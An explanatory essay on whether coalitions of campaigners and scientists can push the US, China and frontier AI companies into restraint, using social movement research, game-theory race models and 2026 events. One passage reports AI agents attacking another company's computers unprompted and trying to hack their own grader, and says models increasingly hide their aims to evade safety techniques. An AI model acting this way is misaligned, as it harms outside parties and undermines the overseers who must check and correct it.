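# Can public and academic alliances move powerful states and companies that have little reason to cooperate on AI?

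## What would count as moving a powerful state or company?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These systems converse, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Very few organisations can build them. Erman and Furendal's *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* attributes this to cost, because machine learning now takes such large resources that breakthroughs come from multinational companies and from start-ups with wealthy backers. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

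The US and Chinese governments therefore have authority over nearly all frontier AI. They can license, subsidise or forbid what companies do on their territory, and both want AI for their economies and armed forces. Most people whom the technology will affect cannot vote in either country and do not sit on any of the companies' boards. Some of them have joined together to press for limits, as earlier campaigners did over nuclear weapons and landmines. Whether such pressure can work depends partly on what counts as success.

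### The actors

Between the two leading states and everyone else stand the middle powers: states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead frontier AI, such as Canada, France, Norway and Singapore. They can host summits, draft treaties and fund research, and campaigners often look to them for help. (A similar phrase, the "global middle", has a different meaning in the study of advocacy. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, introducing a volume on campaigns that cross borders, use it for rising states including India, Brazil and China. On AI, China is one of the two states that outsiders are trying to move.)

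A public alliance consists of campaign groups, unions, churches, professional bodies and citizens who act together for a shared demand. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is a good example because its endorsers agree on little else. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America, alongside groups founded to campaign on AI, such as Pause AI. It is hard to imagine a mass movement of this kind pressing Washington and Beijing equally, because the Chinese state, as Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito note, keeps a sixth of the world's population from taking an active part in transnational campaigns.

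An academic alliance is a group of scientists and scholars who act together across borders through joint statements, assessments or meetings. In the 1970s, an international network of marine pollution experts helped shape the Mediterranean Action Plan, which coastal states agreed to in 1975 under the United Nations Environment Programme to clean up the sea. Chinese and Western computer scientists have similarly met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

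Erman and Furendal distinguish market authority, which comes from economic weight, from epistemic authority, which comes from being a trusted judge of the evidence, and moral authority, which comes from pursuing aims that people widely regard as good. Campaign groups bring mostly moral authority to an alliance, and scholars bring mostly epistemic authority. But AI companies have epistemic authority as well as market authority, because their researchers publish much of the work that regulators read. A minister may already have heard from a model's developers before a professor raises concerns about it.

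Powerful states and companies are hard to move because they have weak incentives to cooperate. Restraint would hurt them soon and for certain, while the benefit would come later, go to everyone, or depend on rivals holding back too. A company that delays a product for extra safety tests loses customers this quarter. If the tests avert an accident, the public benefits, and so do competitors who never ran any. Similarly, a government that limits its own laboratories risks losing military advantage. Governments still have some reason to cooperate, since none wants an AI disaster on its own soil, but an outsider who asks a state or company for restraint is usually asking it to accept a loss it would rather avoid.

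### Five kinds of result

Campaigners, journalists and governments use the word "success" for different events, from a front-page story to a dismantled weapon. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink faced this problem when they studied human rights and environmental campaigns in the 1990s. They distinguished five kinds of influence: on the agenda, on what states and international organisations say, on their procedures, on policy, and on behaviour. Sikkink restates these distinctions in the volume that Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito introduce.

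A scale for AI can follow theirs, except that at the top level the new behaviour must require the actor to give something up. Companies and states often change their conduct for convenience, so a change that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence that outsiders can move them against their interests.

An invented case shows the steps. A coalition of unions, churches and computer scientists demands that Halcyon, a company that builds frontier models, let independent inspectors test every new model before release.

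1. The subject gets attention. Newspapers cover the demand, a parliamentary committee holds a hearing, and Halcyon's executives have to answer questions. Their position stays where it was.
2. Officials or executives change their words. Halcyon's chief executive, who used to dismiss outside testing as needless, now describes it in speeches as essential.
3. They accept a procedure, such as talks or reporting. Halcyon joins quarterly meetings with a government testing institute and hands over the results of its own tests. It can still release whatever it likes, and it can walk out of the meetings.
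4. They accept a binding rule. Parliament forbids the release of any frontier model without an inspector's certificate, and Halcyon drops its opposition and submits to the law.
5. They make a costly change. Inspectors find a serious fault in a finished model. Halcyon holds the model back for five months, during which a foreign rival sells a similar one and takes a fifth of Halcyon's customers.

For a state, the stages would be press coverage, ministers' speeches, talks, a treaty, and finally giving up a project or weapon. Actors need not go through the stages in order. If Halcyon had delayed its model with no law requiring it to, that would still have been a costly change. A law can also bind a company but cost it nothing, if it forbids only what nobody had planned to do. Halcyon could also return to an earlier stage by lobbying the next parliament to repeal the certificate.

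Some events of 2026 look alike in headlines but rank differently on the scale. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that in September, legislators in both the United States and Britain had bills before them to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill, which came from the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The British effort got a good deal of attention but did not change what the government said.

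The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to open new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), which is a procedural step. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*), but neither company moved, because they did not reach an agreement.

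Outsiders tend to do better on the lower steps, so success there is a poor guide to whether they will sway the final decision. Renaissance Numérique's *AI Governance* (2025), a French think tank's account of discussions among more than 60 experts, divides an institution's decision into setting the agenda, drafting, validating, implementing and reviewing. Civil society, in which the report includes academics, has many ways to shape the agenda, few to influence validation, and more again at the review. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) similarly concludes from a decade of studies that protest has most influence when politicians are still deciding which issues to take up.

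### Did the campaign cause it?

What counts is counterfactual influence, the difference the alliance made compared with what would have happened without it. If Halcyon delays its model for five months, the coalition will claim a victory, and it may be right. But Halcyon's engineers may have already fallen behind schedule, and its executives may have been glad of a respectable reason for a delay they could not avoid.

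Even in cases that look obvious, it can be hard to tell whether a protest caused the outcome. In the summer of 1995, Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called a boycott, drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, particularly in Germany, sales fell, and the company abandoned the plan. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, accepts this as a significant victory but warns that we cannot rule out in advance that a third party, perhaps a senior politician, caused the retreat. He raises the same difficulty about the 1989 protests in East Germany. An official commemoration in Leipzig that January drew 150 to 200 protesters, by the autumn the Monday marches drew between 110,000 and 450,000 people, and the regime fell. But Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in Moscow had already loosened the alliance that supported such regimes, and without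 that change the marches might have stayed small.

Sometimes a group gains without campaigning much. Amenta and colleagues cite a study of American affirmative action rules by the sociologist John Skrentny. Organisations for Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians made little effort to have their members covered, but their members were covered anyway. White ethnic groups asked for the same benefits and failed because of how policymakers saw them. Anyone who judged influence by results alone would credit the first set of organisations with gains they did little to win.

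Researchers on environmental treaties have made the same mistake. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Betsill and Corell (2001) complain that their field had largely taken the influence of campaign groups for granted. They propose a stricter standard, under which a group has influence when it deliberately passes on information that changes what negotiators do. To meet this standard, a historian has to show a link between the information and the negotiators' conduct, and four sorts of evidence can help.

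Timing is the easiest to check. If Halcyon's board settled on the delay in March and the campaign began in May, the campaign did not cause it. If the campaign came first, that is much weaker evidence that it did cause the delay, because elections, accidents and rivals' announcements in the same period could also explain it. Many campaigns also work over years, through parties and courts, so a historian who looks only for a quick reaction will miss their effects.

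Internal records are stronger evidence. Amenta and colleagues would have a historian show that a movement changed leaders' plans, the content of their proposals, the votes that decided a law, or how and how quickly officials carried it out. Historians usually rely on documents from the time, testimony and memoirs to show this. Board minutes in which Halcyon's directors discuss the coalition and drop a launch date they had meant to keep would come close to proving that the coalition moved the company. Such records are scarce for frontier AI. Companies guard theirs, the Chinese government publishes little about how it decides, and Renaissance Numérique found that even bodies that invite public comments seldom tell contributors what became of them. Judgements about AI in 2026 therefore have to be more tentative than judgements about the Cold War, whose archives have partly opened.

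Comparison with similar cases can stand in for missing documents. If another company of Halcyon's size, with the same sort of model and no campaign against it, also delayed by five months, the coalition's claim looks weak. But fair comparisons are hard to find. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles covering 54 movements or movement organisations, mainly the largest American movements, which were the most likely to have mattered. All but four of the 54 showed at least one positive link between the movement and a political outcome. Among analyses of labour, black civil rights and feminism, 3 of 24 found weak influence or none, while among those of all other movements, 13 of 30 found weak, no or negative influence. Frontier AI will offer even fewer comparisons, because it has only two leading states and a handful of companies.

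The strongest evidence of influence is what a state or company does when cooperating goes against its interests. Chow quotes former American officials who defend the talks with China as a way for Washington to learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government with that motive might well have agreed to talk without being asked by scientists or campaigners, so the agreement is weak evidence of their influence. Halcyon's decision to withhold its model while a rival takes its customers is much harder to explain by self-interest.

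These are also the cases where outsiders most often fail. Amenta and colleagues list policies with large political or material resources at stake, and those that concern the military, among the policies that scholars have found hardest for movements to influence. They mention one study that found the antiwar movement had no effect on military spending. Frontier AI has large resources at stake and also concerns the military.

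Fuller reporting can make conduct look worse even when it has not worsened, a problem Sikkink calls the information paradox. Two widely used scores of state repression rate Brazil as worse under democracy than in the last years of its military government. She attributes this largely to changes in the reports from which researchers calculate the scores. Early reports drew on few sources and dealt mainly with political prisoners and the torture and killing of opponents, while later ones could draw on hundreds of local groups and also counted police brutality. For the same reason, an AI company that begins to publish its safety failures could look worse than a competitor that does not.

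### Whose demands?

Alliances want different things from governments and companies. Ekō, a campaign group that endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, collects signatures on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, a page that welcomes AI tools people can control but calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have made the wider demand of a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A government could grant the narrower demand and still allow most of what the moratorium's supporters oppose. Other coalitions may want faster development, to advance medicine or to stay ahead of a rival state. A minister who faces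 several alliances at once can choose the one whose demand is easiest to grant.

An alliance's strength is also no measure of its merits. Renaissance Numérique asks whether civil society organisations truly represent the people they speak for, and a well-organised coalition can press for a harmful rule. Researchers who study movements routinely separate influence from merit. For example, the research that Amenta and colleagues review includes the Ku Klux Klan, whose us-against-them message attracted members but then hurt it in elections.

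## Why do the leading states and companies have weak reasons to cooperate?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two rival states, A and B, are both developing frontier AI. Each can either restrain itself, going slowly enough to make its systems safe, or race. The table shows how much each state values each outcome, with A's number first.

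| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust does not solve this, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still gain by racing. A penalty would solve it if it reliably reduced the payoff from racing by more than 1.

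Now suppose both governments come to see the race as dangerous, and so value mutual restraint at 5, while the other numbers stay the same. A now does better to restrain itself if B does (5 against 4), but still does better to race if B races (1 against 0). A's best choice depends on p, the chance that B restrains itself. Restraint gives A an average of 5p, and racing gives it 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Restraint is the better choice when 5p is greater than 1 + 3p, which means p must be greater than 1/2.

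This is an assurance game, in which two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can still end up racing because each doubts the other will hold back. For example, if each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will show restraint, its expected payoff could be 2 from restraint and 2.2 from racing, so both would race.

The threshold of 1/2 depends on these payoffs. If being left behind would be a disaster, worth −3 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when a state is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will also show restraint.

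### Which game are they playing?

People who disagree about whether states can cooperate on AI often disagree about the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety becomes less secure if its rival carries on, so both cut safety to the minimum. The argument depends on the assumption that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI is a more distant one.

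Many American policymakers and think tanks hold a similar view. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, they see the contest as zero-sum and expect whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across the board, to use it to win a strategic advantage. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applied this reasoning to the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. It pointed out that shortly after the call appeared, the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

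Others think that uncontrolled AI would ruin the winner along with the loser, and that mutual restraint is therefore better than winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to Katzke and Futerman and to Young, who describe the race as a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a policy that fits this view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks it should resume only if China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens.

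The leading states and companies may have even less reason to cooperate than either game suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players score 2 each in a round if both develop AI unsafely, but only 1 each if both develop it safely, so they have no reason to cooperate in any single round. They face a dilemma only when the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two safe players can then expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 per cent. On these figures, a government that puts the risk at 20 per cent would want a deal, but would have no reason to negotiate if it put the risk at 5 per cent.

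How much reason rivals have to cooperate depends on a few disputed facts: how likely the race is to end in a loss of control, how bad that would be, how long the winner's advantage would last, and whether each side could tell that the other was holding back. It may also vary by subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which is an assurance game. If that is right, two rivals might agree on how to test models long before they agree to limit them.

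### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of such a race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has n teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

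A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. If it is below 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

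The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity matters a great deal too. If it falls to 0.5, the 60 per cent in the table drops to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead. However, extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

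This does not necessarily count against campaigners who demand openness from AI companies, because the information in the model is about how capable each team is, while most campaigners want to know how careful it is. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement would need.

Later work changes some of these assumptions. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause completely. They let the cost of losing control exceed everything a state could gain by winning. Four outcomes are then possible:

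- If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses without needing any promise from the other.
- If they fear it too little, both race. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- In between, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, as in the assurance game, and the result depends on trust.
- Sometimes the leader pauses but the state behind it races, because it sees a chance to overtake. (The players in the 2026 race experiment also turned to unsafe development when they fell behind.)

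A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. So does some doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. This is good evidence of what scientists and voters think, but the model depends on what presidents and party leaders believe. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban.

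### What governments would give up

Two countries can both grow richer from AI, but only one can hold a military lead over the other. *GT-HarmBench* includes a scenario in which a defence minister is negotiating with a rival over drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister's own laboratories already fly prototypes, and the public at home fears both falling behind and unleashing weapons that nobody can control. A strict limit would keep the two sides roughly equal and reduce the chance of an accidental war, but a minister who observed it alone would give up an advantage.

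The economic stakes are also large. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and reports that China's AI investment was set to grow by 48 per cent in 2025, to $98 billion. Each government hopes for a lead that its rival could never match and fears that the rival will get one.

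The paper identifies different obstacles in the United States and China. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, so the US government could regulate them without an international agreement and gains little from binding itself to one. At present it would rather protect them from regulation altogether. The Chinese government cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' training methods or to the weights of their models (the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine how it behaves).

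The Chinese objection is hard to overcome because an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival might also give it the technology. Anyone who copies a model's weights has more or less copied the model. American companies treat the weights as a trade secret, so they would probably resist Chinese inspectors just as firmly.

Even governments that want to check their own companies find it difficult. Wilkinson and colleagues note that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, and rely on what developers choose to report or show them. Without independent evidence of what the models can do, governments will struggle to agree whether anyone has broken a rule.

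The two governments have moved a little towards cooperation since the paper appeared in March 2026. They agreed in May to hold talks, and in the autumn the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither step limits what they can build. American domestic policy has changed less than September's public alarm might suggest. At the end of that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

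Most middle powers want access to AI and get it from American or Chinese companies, which makes them less likely to push for limits, even though they have less to lose. Chatham House gives the example of Britain, whose government promised to regulate AI, then concentrated on attracting American investment. In the European Union, France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on the most general models because they feared for their competitiveness. Many poorer countries also put access to chips and data ahead of making their own rules.

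States also compete through the AI rules they promote. Federica Marconi, a researcher at Italy's Institute of International Affairs, argues in CIVICUS's *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool* that the United States, China and the European Union each promote an approach that suits their strategic position. A proposal from one of them can therefore look to the others like an attempt to gain an advantage, even when it would make everyone safer.

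### What companies would give up

AI companies compete for revenue, investors and staff. Anthropic's finances show this pressure in unusual detail because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and filed an amended prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue for July to September was $16.956 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought on short contracts, which costs more than power booked years ahead, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

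Anthropic's quarterly net loss of $23.3 billion is not an emergency. It came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

Anthropic's spending commitments to suppliers are a better measure of the pressure. They total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, or roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Committing this much makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. A company that held back its next model while its rivals released theirs would still have to pay for the data centres, unless it could cancel the contracts or resell the capacity. Customers are also getting cheaper offers. Nolan notes that price cuts on new models and contractual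 discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show that it was even further from making a profit. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. A company losing this much needs investors who believe it will be among the winners. Investors constantly compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, surpassing OpenAI's valuation for the first time.

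These sums are also far larger than what governments spend on oversight. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter averaged about $190 million a day. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with £100 million for two years.

The sharpest conflict between safety and competition concerns the use of AI to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it very carefully "if at all". Six weeks later, in its October prospectus, Anthropic asked investors for money to pursue it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the prospectus as making AI-accelerated research the core of the business plan and telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.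 The November amendment adds that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

Competition for staff can, however, push companies to take safety more seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Other companies, he writes, then nearly always took more interest in those practices. He has an interest in telling the story this way, but many researchers do seem to care about safety. According to the American think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

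The law also does not require Anthropic to put profit first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors may therefore accept a loss for the sake of safety, but customers can still leave if they do.

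### How the two levels lock together

Governments that oppose regulation point to foreign rivals, and companies can point to domestic rivals as well. In a paper on the state of the AI contest in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage over China in computing power allows them to. Anthropic also faces competition at home from OpenAI and Google.

Amodei's three-step September plan shows how these reasons depend on one another, with companies waiting for each other and for the US government, and the US government waiting for China. Anthropic would take the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The second step, limiting the pace of progress in democratic countries, needs the other companies to join, and some forms of coordination would need government help because of legal obstacles. The third needs an understanding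 with authoritarian governments.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Trent suspects that the leading companies like the idea because it would protect them from newcomers. A simpler reason to be cautious about their agreement is that, in both games above, a player loses nothing by saying that everyone should slow down together.

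The steps Anthropic has taken alone are more informative, and so far they are modest. By November it had committed to an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, and to a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. They estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would add two or three days, though they suspect this is a little low. Amodei still rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

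Outsiders can't easily tell whether the foreign rival is a real constraint or an excuse. They would need to know how far behind the rival is and how it would respond to restraint, and the people who know most about this usually work for the companies and governments that cite the rival.

### The case for a shared interest

Some people think this picture exaggerates the conflict, because the leading states and companies already have strong selfish reasons to want limits, such as the risk of accidents. In the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the system that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he fears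 that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An attack on that scale would hurt both American and Chinese companies.

Liability also gives companies only a weak reason to cooperate. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that cannot insure itself has good reason to be careful, but liability deters it only up to the value of what it owns. If an accident did ten times that much damage, the public would bear most of the loss, and the company would have no financial reason to guard against that part.

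The fear of losing control of AI is the most important reason to cooperate, because it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. Anthropic tells investors that AI may pose existential risks to humanity, and that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, in part by hiding their aims. Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. If the leaders in Washington and Beijing held similar views, both would find restraint much more attractive.

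Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that shared danger will be enough to make governments cooperate before something goes badly wrong. Experts had long understood the risks of nuclear power, they note, but governments accepted binding conventions on nuclear safety only after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They argue that an agreement on AI would require governments to agree at least on basic facts about the danger, and that governments do not yet do so. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification methods, so that the two governments could act quickly if they later wanted a limit.

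## By what routes can outsiders change the choices of the powerful?

The governments in the two games above choose alone, and their preferences never change. Real governments take advice, need support at home and care at least a little about what other governments think of them. Companies need customers and staff. Each of these gives outsiders a way to influence decisions, and scholars have studied five such routes.

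### Expert persuasion

Officials who do not understand a problem cannot easily tell where their country's interest lies. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a collection of case studies, argues that this gives power to networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, tests of evidence and policy aims. He calls such a network an epistemic community. A shared faith in the scientific method is not enough, because people who have it can still interpret ambiguous data in opposite ways.

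The process often begins with a shock, either a crisis that shows officials their habits no longer work or news of the experts' own findings. Officials then ask for advice, and the experts explain what is causing the problem and what each policy would probably do. Officials revise their idea of the national interest in response. If the experts' network reaches into several countries, their governments may come to want similar things. Finally, members of the network take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their influence can outlast the crisis. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) report in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that the ecologists behind the Mediterranean clean-up persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

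Experts are most likely to influence leaders when the leaders are unsure what to do and the experts agree. Haas observes that when experts split into factions, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. But experts need not agree completely. Adler (1992) found that the American arms control experts whose ideas led to the 1972 treaty on missile defences were several factions with common rivals. AI researchers may lack even that much common ground, because they disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

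The evidence for expert influence is mixed. Haas notes that earlier studies of scientists' effect on American policy found it slight and short-lived, and he accepts that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve. His contributors disagree about whether leaders defer to credible advice or accept only advice that serves aims they already had. Later research has done little to settle this because, as Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, most of it consists of single case studies of scientists.

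### Pressure at home

A leader who negotiates abroad also has to satisfy people at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes the leader as sitting at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with party figures, ministries and interest groups. He uses the term "win-set" for the range of agreements that would get enough support at home. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

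Suppose states A and B are negotiating over the inspection of AI laboratories, on a scale from 0 (no inspection) to 10 (inspectors can examine everything, including model weights). A's legislature would accept anything from 3 upwards, and B's leaders would accept anything up to 6, so they might settle anywhere from 3 to 6. If campaigners in A persuade legislators to reject anything below 5, any deal will be fairly strict, because A's negotiators can truthfully say that a weaker one would fail at home. American negotiators used this argument over the Panama Canal, when they warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if the campaigners raise the minimum to 7, there will be no deal. Companies that dislike inspection can likewise persuade legislators to reject anything strict.

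Pressure from abroad works best when someone inside the government already agrees with it. Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Putnam concludes that the foreign pressure was necessary but would have failed without allies inside each government.

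The idea also applies outside democracies. In 1930 Japan's unelected military had a special role in deciding whether the country ratified a naval treaty. China's leaders presumably need the consent of generals, ministries and senior party figures for any serious limit on AI, but outsiders know little about what those people would accept and have few ways to influence them.

### Appeals to foreign allies

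Campaigners whose own government ignores them can look for help abroad, a route Keck and Sikkink called the boomerang. As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it, local activists turn to international campaign groups, which persuade foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on the activists' government. The campaign against apartheid in South Africa is a well-known example.

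The foreign allies need leverage over the target, such as trade, aid or military support. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United Nations and the World Bank may have leverage over weak states, but that networks can rarely coerce powerful states and have to persuade them. This is a serious limitation for AI, since most middle powers depend on American or Chinese technology. Middle powers have more leverage over companies that want to sell to them, so an American group that fails to persuade the US government might do better by lobbying the European Union.

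Campaigns can also start at the international level. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes international groups that bring local activists into a campaign after meeting an obstacle in international policy. Such a campaign may have a weaker claim to speak for local people, because they did not ask for it. A government that wants to dismiss AI safety as a foreign project would find it easier to attack than a campaign that began locally.

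### Norms that spread

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade some states to adopt it, often against strong opposition. Once enough states have adopted it, the norm "cascades", meaning that other states follow quickly, even where nobody at home is demanding it. Eventually people take it for granted and stop arguing about it.

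Women's suffrage spread slowly at first, then much faster. It took from 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls in New York State, until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did. Governments joined because they wanted to look legitimate, fit in with their peers, or think well of themselves.

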